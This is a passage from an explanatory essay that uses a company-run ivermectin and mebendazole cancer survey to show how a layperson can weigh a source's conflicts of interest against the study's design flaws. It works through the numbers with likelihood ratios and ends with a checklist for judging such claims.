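*Chair of President's Cancer Panel Co-Authors Ivermectin Cancer Study* (Bragman, 2026) reports that all the authors declared ties to The Wellness Company, which sells the capsules. McCullough is the company's chief scientific officer and Risch is its chief epidemiologist. Journals have retracted some of McCullough's COVID-19 research, and Risch was still promoting hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in late 2025, long after large trials had found no benefit. These facts should lower the neighbour's trust because they concern money and the handling of evidence. The authors' opposition to COVID-19 vaccines and Donald Trump's choice of Risch to chair the President's Cancer Panel should lower it much less.

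The authors also classed their project as a quality check on a clinical service, which meant that no ethics board had to review it. Hulscher then called it "very, very promising research" in a video. This inconsistency is another reason to doubt the authors' care, but it isn't evidence about whether the capsules shrink tumours.

The neighbour would find the more serious problems, which are in the study's design, in the paper's one-page summary. They would be just as serious if a famous hospital had done the work. The study had no comparison group, and nobody examined the patients or looked at their scans. Many patients were also having chemotherapy (28%), radiotherapy (21%) or surgery (20%). At the start, 63% already said their cancer wasn't spreading, which the study would later count as a benefit. And 75 of the 197 never answered the second questionnaire, perhaps because some were too ill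 or had died.

If all 75 had got worse, the ratio would be 52%, and if none had, it would be 90%. The reported confidence interval of 77% to 90% allows only for chance.

A useless drug could easily produce the 84%. Suppose that with their usual care, 85% of the 124 patients whose cancer wasn't spreading would have stayed that way for six months, and half of the other 73 would have had their cancer controlled. Then 142 patients would be doing well and 55 badly. If 72% of those doing well and 36% of those doing badly answered the second questionnaire, there would be 122 answers, 102 of them good, which is 84%.

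Carnahan (2026), a Colorado doctor who sells supplements and thinks the laboratory evidence for both drugs is promising, lists nearly all of these faults. Her criticism is more convincing than that of the two experts Bragman quotes most, who both have roles at the institute that publishes his article. The authors themselves say their findings need testing in randomised trials, but also call them "a compelling clinical signal".

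The neighbour can estimate how much the source and the design each weaken the evidence. He starts with a 2% chance that the drugs work, the figure used earlier for old drugs that do well in a test tube. Suppose a neutral hospital running the same survey would get a result this good 65% of the time if the drugs work and 50% of the time if they don't. For a randomised trial, he can use the earlier rates of 80% and 20%. He assumes the company would turn a quarter of its unfavourable results into favourable ones.

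| Study | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by the company | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Same survey by a neutral hospital | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Favourable randomised trial by the company | 2.1 | 4.2% |
| Favourable randomised trial by a neutral team | 4 | 7.5% |

The survey is weak evidence mainly because of its design. Neutral researchers would barely have improved it, whereas the company could have offered much better evidence by running a proper trial.

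*Ivermectin isn't a cancer miracle drug, but influencers claim otherwise* (Boatman, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the paper more than 85,000 times before the journal published it. The journal soon issued an expression of concern but had not retracted the paper by July. The Skeptic's *Ivermectin is a genuinely great drug* adds that the editors were investigating the paper's data and ethical oversight. A retraction for unreliable data would return the neighbour to 2%.

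### What the official trials have found

There is very little evidence so far on whether ivermectin helps treat cancer in people. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, are giving it with immunotherapy to people with an aggressive breast cancer that has spread. Macmillan Cancer Support's *Cancer and ivermectin* reports that the cancer had shrunk in one of the first eight patients, who was also receiving the immunotherapy. Eight patients are too few to show much either way. The registry entry, *Ivermectin in Combination With Balstilimab or Pembrolizumab*, gave a target of 34 patients and an expected completion date of October 2026. Nobody seems to have published final results yet.

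Macmillan found no other trial of ivermectin for cancer on the main international register, though researchers in Florida have proposed an 80-person safety study that would run until December 2027. The National Cancer Institute promised its laboratory results within "a few months" of January 2026, but none seem to have come out. In October the pharmacologist Joe Graedon and Teresa Graedon wrote in The Vindicator's *Is there evidence ivermectin fights cancer?* (2026) that they knew of no large, well-controlled trial.

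Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has promoted the idea that the government and drug companies suppressed ivermectin because nobody could profit from it. He is now the US health secretary, his department includes the cancer institute, and Risch's panel oversees the national cancer programme. If a proper trial still doesn't happen, it will be harder to blame hostile officials.

A useful trial would take patients with one kind of cancer at one stage and randomly assign them to the capsules or a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. The researchers would publish the plan before it began and agree on the dose with the drugs' supporters. Doctors who didn't know who got the capsules would read the scans, and the researchers would account for every patient, including those who died. If half of the patients on placebo would get worse within six months, a trial of about 340 people, not many more than the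 company enrolled, would have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cut this to 35%.

A trial this strict would find a benefit from a useless drug only 2.5% of the time. If it found no benefit, the neighbour's estimate would fall from 2.4% to 0.5%, which would be enough to settle whether the drug has a benefit of that size. If it did find one, his estimate would rise to 44%, and a second trial with the same result would raise it to 96%. Detecting small benefits would take far more patients.

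### A checklist

1. Write down the exact claim, and keep it apart from any claim that someone is hiding it.
2. Choose a prior from how often claims of that kind prove true.
3. Estimate how likely the source would be to say this if it were false, mainly from how it has handled evidence before. Unless the source is wrong more often than chance, its support can't take the claim below the prior.
4. Find out what independent experts have concluded and whether they have looked. Count their verdict once. If the movement says that they are hiding something, estimate how many people would have to keep quiet.
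5. Name the decision, and work out the threshold from the harm of each mistake.
6. Stop if no likely finding would carry the probability across the threshold, or if a check would cost more than it is worth.
7. Otherwise start with the cheapest checks, such as whether there was a comparison group, how many patients went missing and what other trials exist. After each one, ask again whether to stop.
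8. Let what you have checked replace your opinion of the source, and keep the discount for what you haven't.

A conclusion is most useful if it keeps the discount and the evidence apart. The neighbour's might read:

- **Claim:** ivermectin with mebendazole helps cancer patients.
- **Before any support:** 2%, because few old drugs that work in a test tube help patients.
- **On the activist's word alone:** 2.2%, since she would probably say this anyway.
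- **After reading the study, instead of relying on her word:** 2.4%. It had no comparison group, 75 patients are missing and the seller ran it.
- **Action:** not instead of chemotherapy, which would need 86%.
- **What would change this:** a randomised trial with scans.

Someone who disagrees can see which line to dispute. The activist could argue, without defending the company, that the prior is too low. If he had told her only that there was "no evidence", she could have pointed to the study, and if he had said only that cranks wrote it, she could have asked what was wrong with it.
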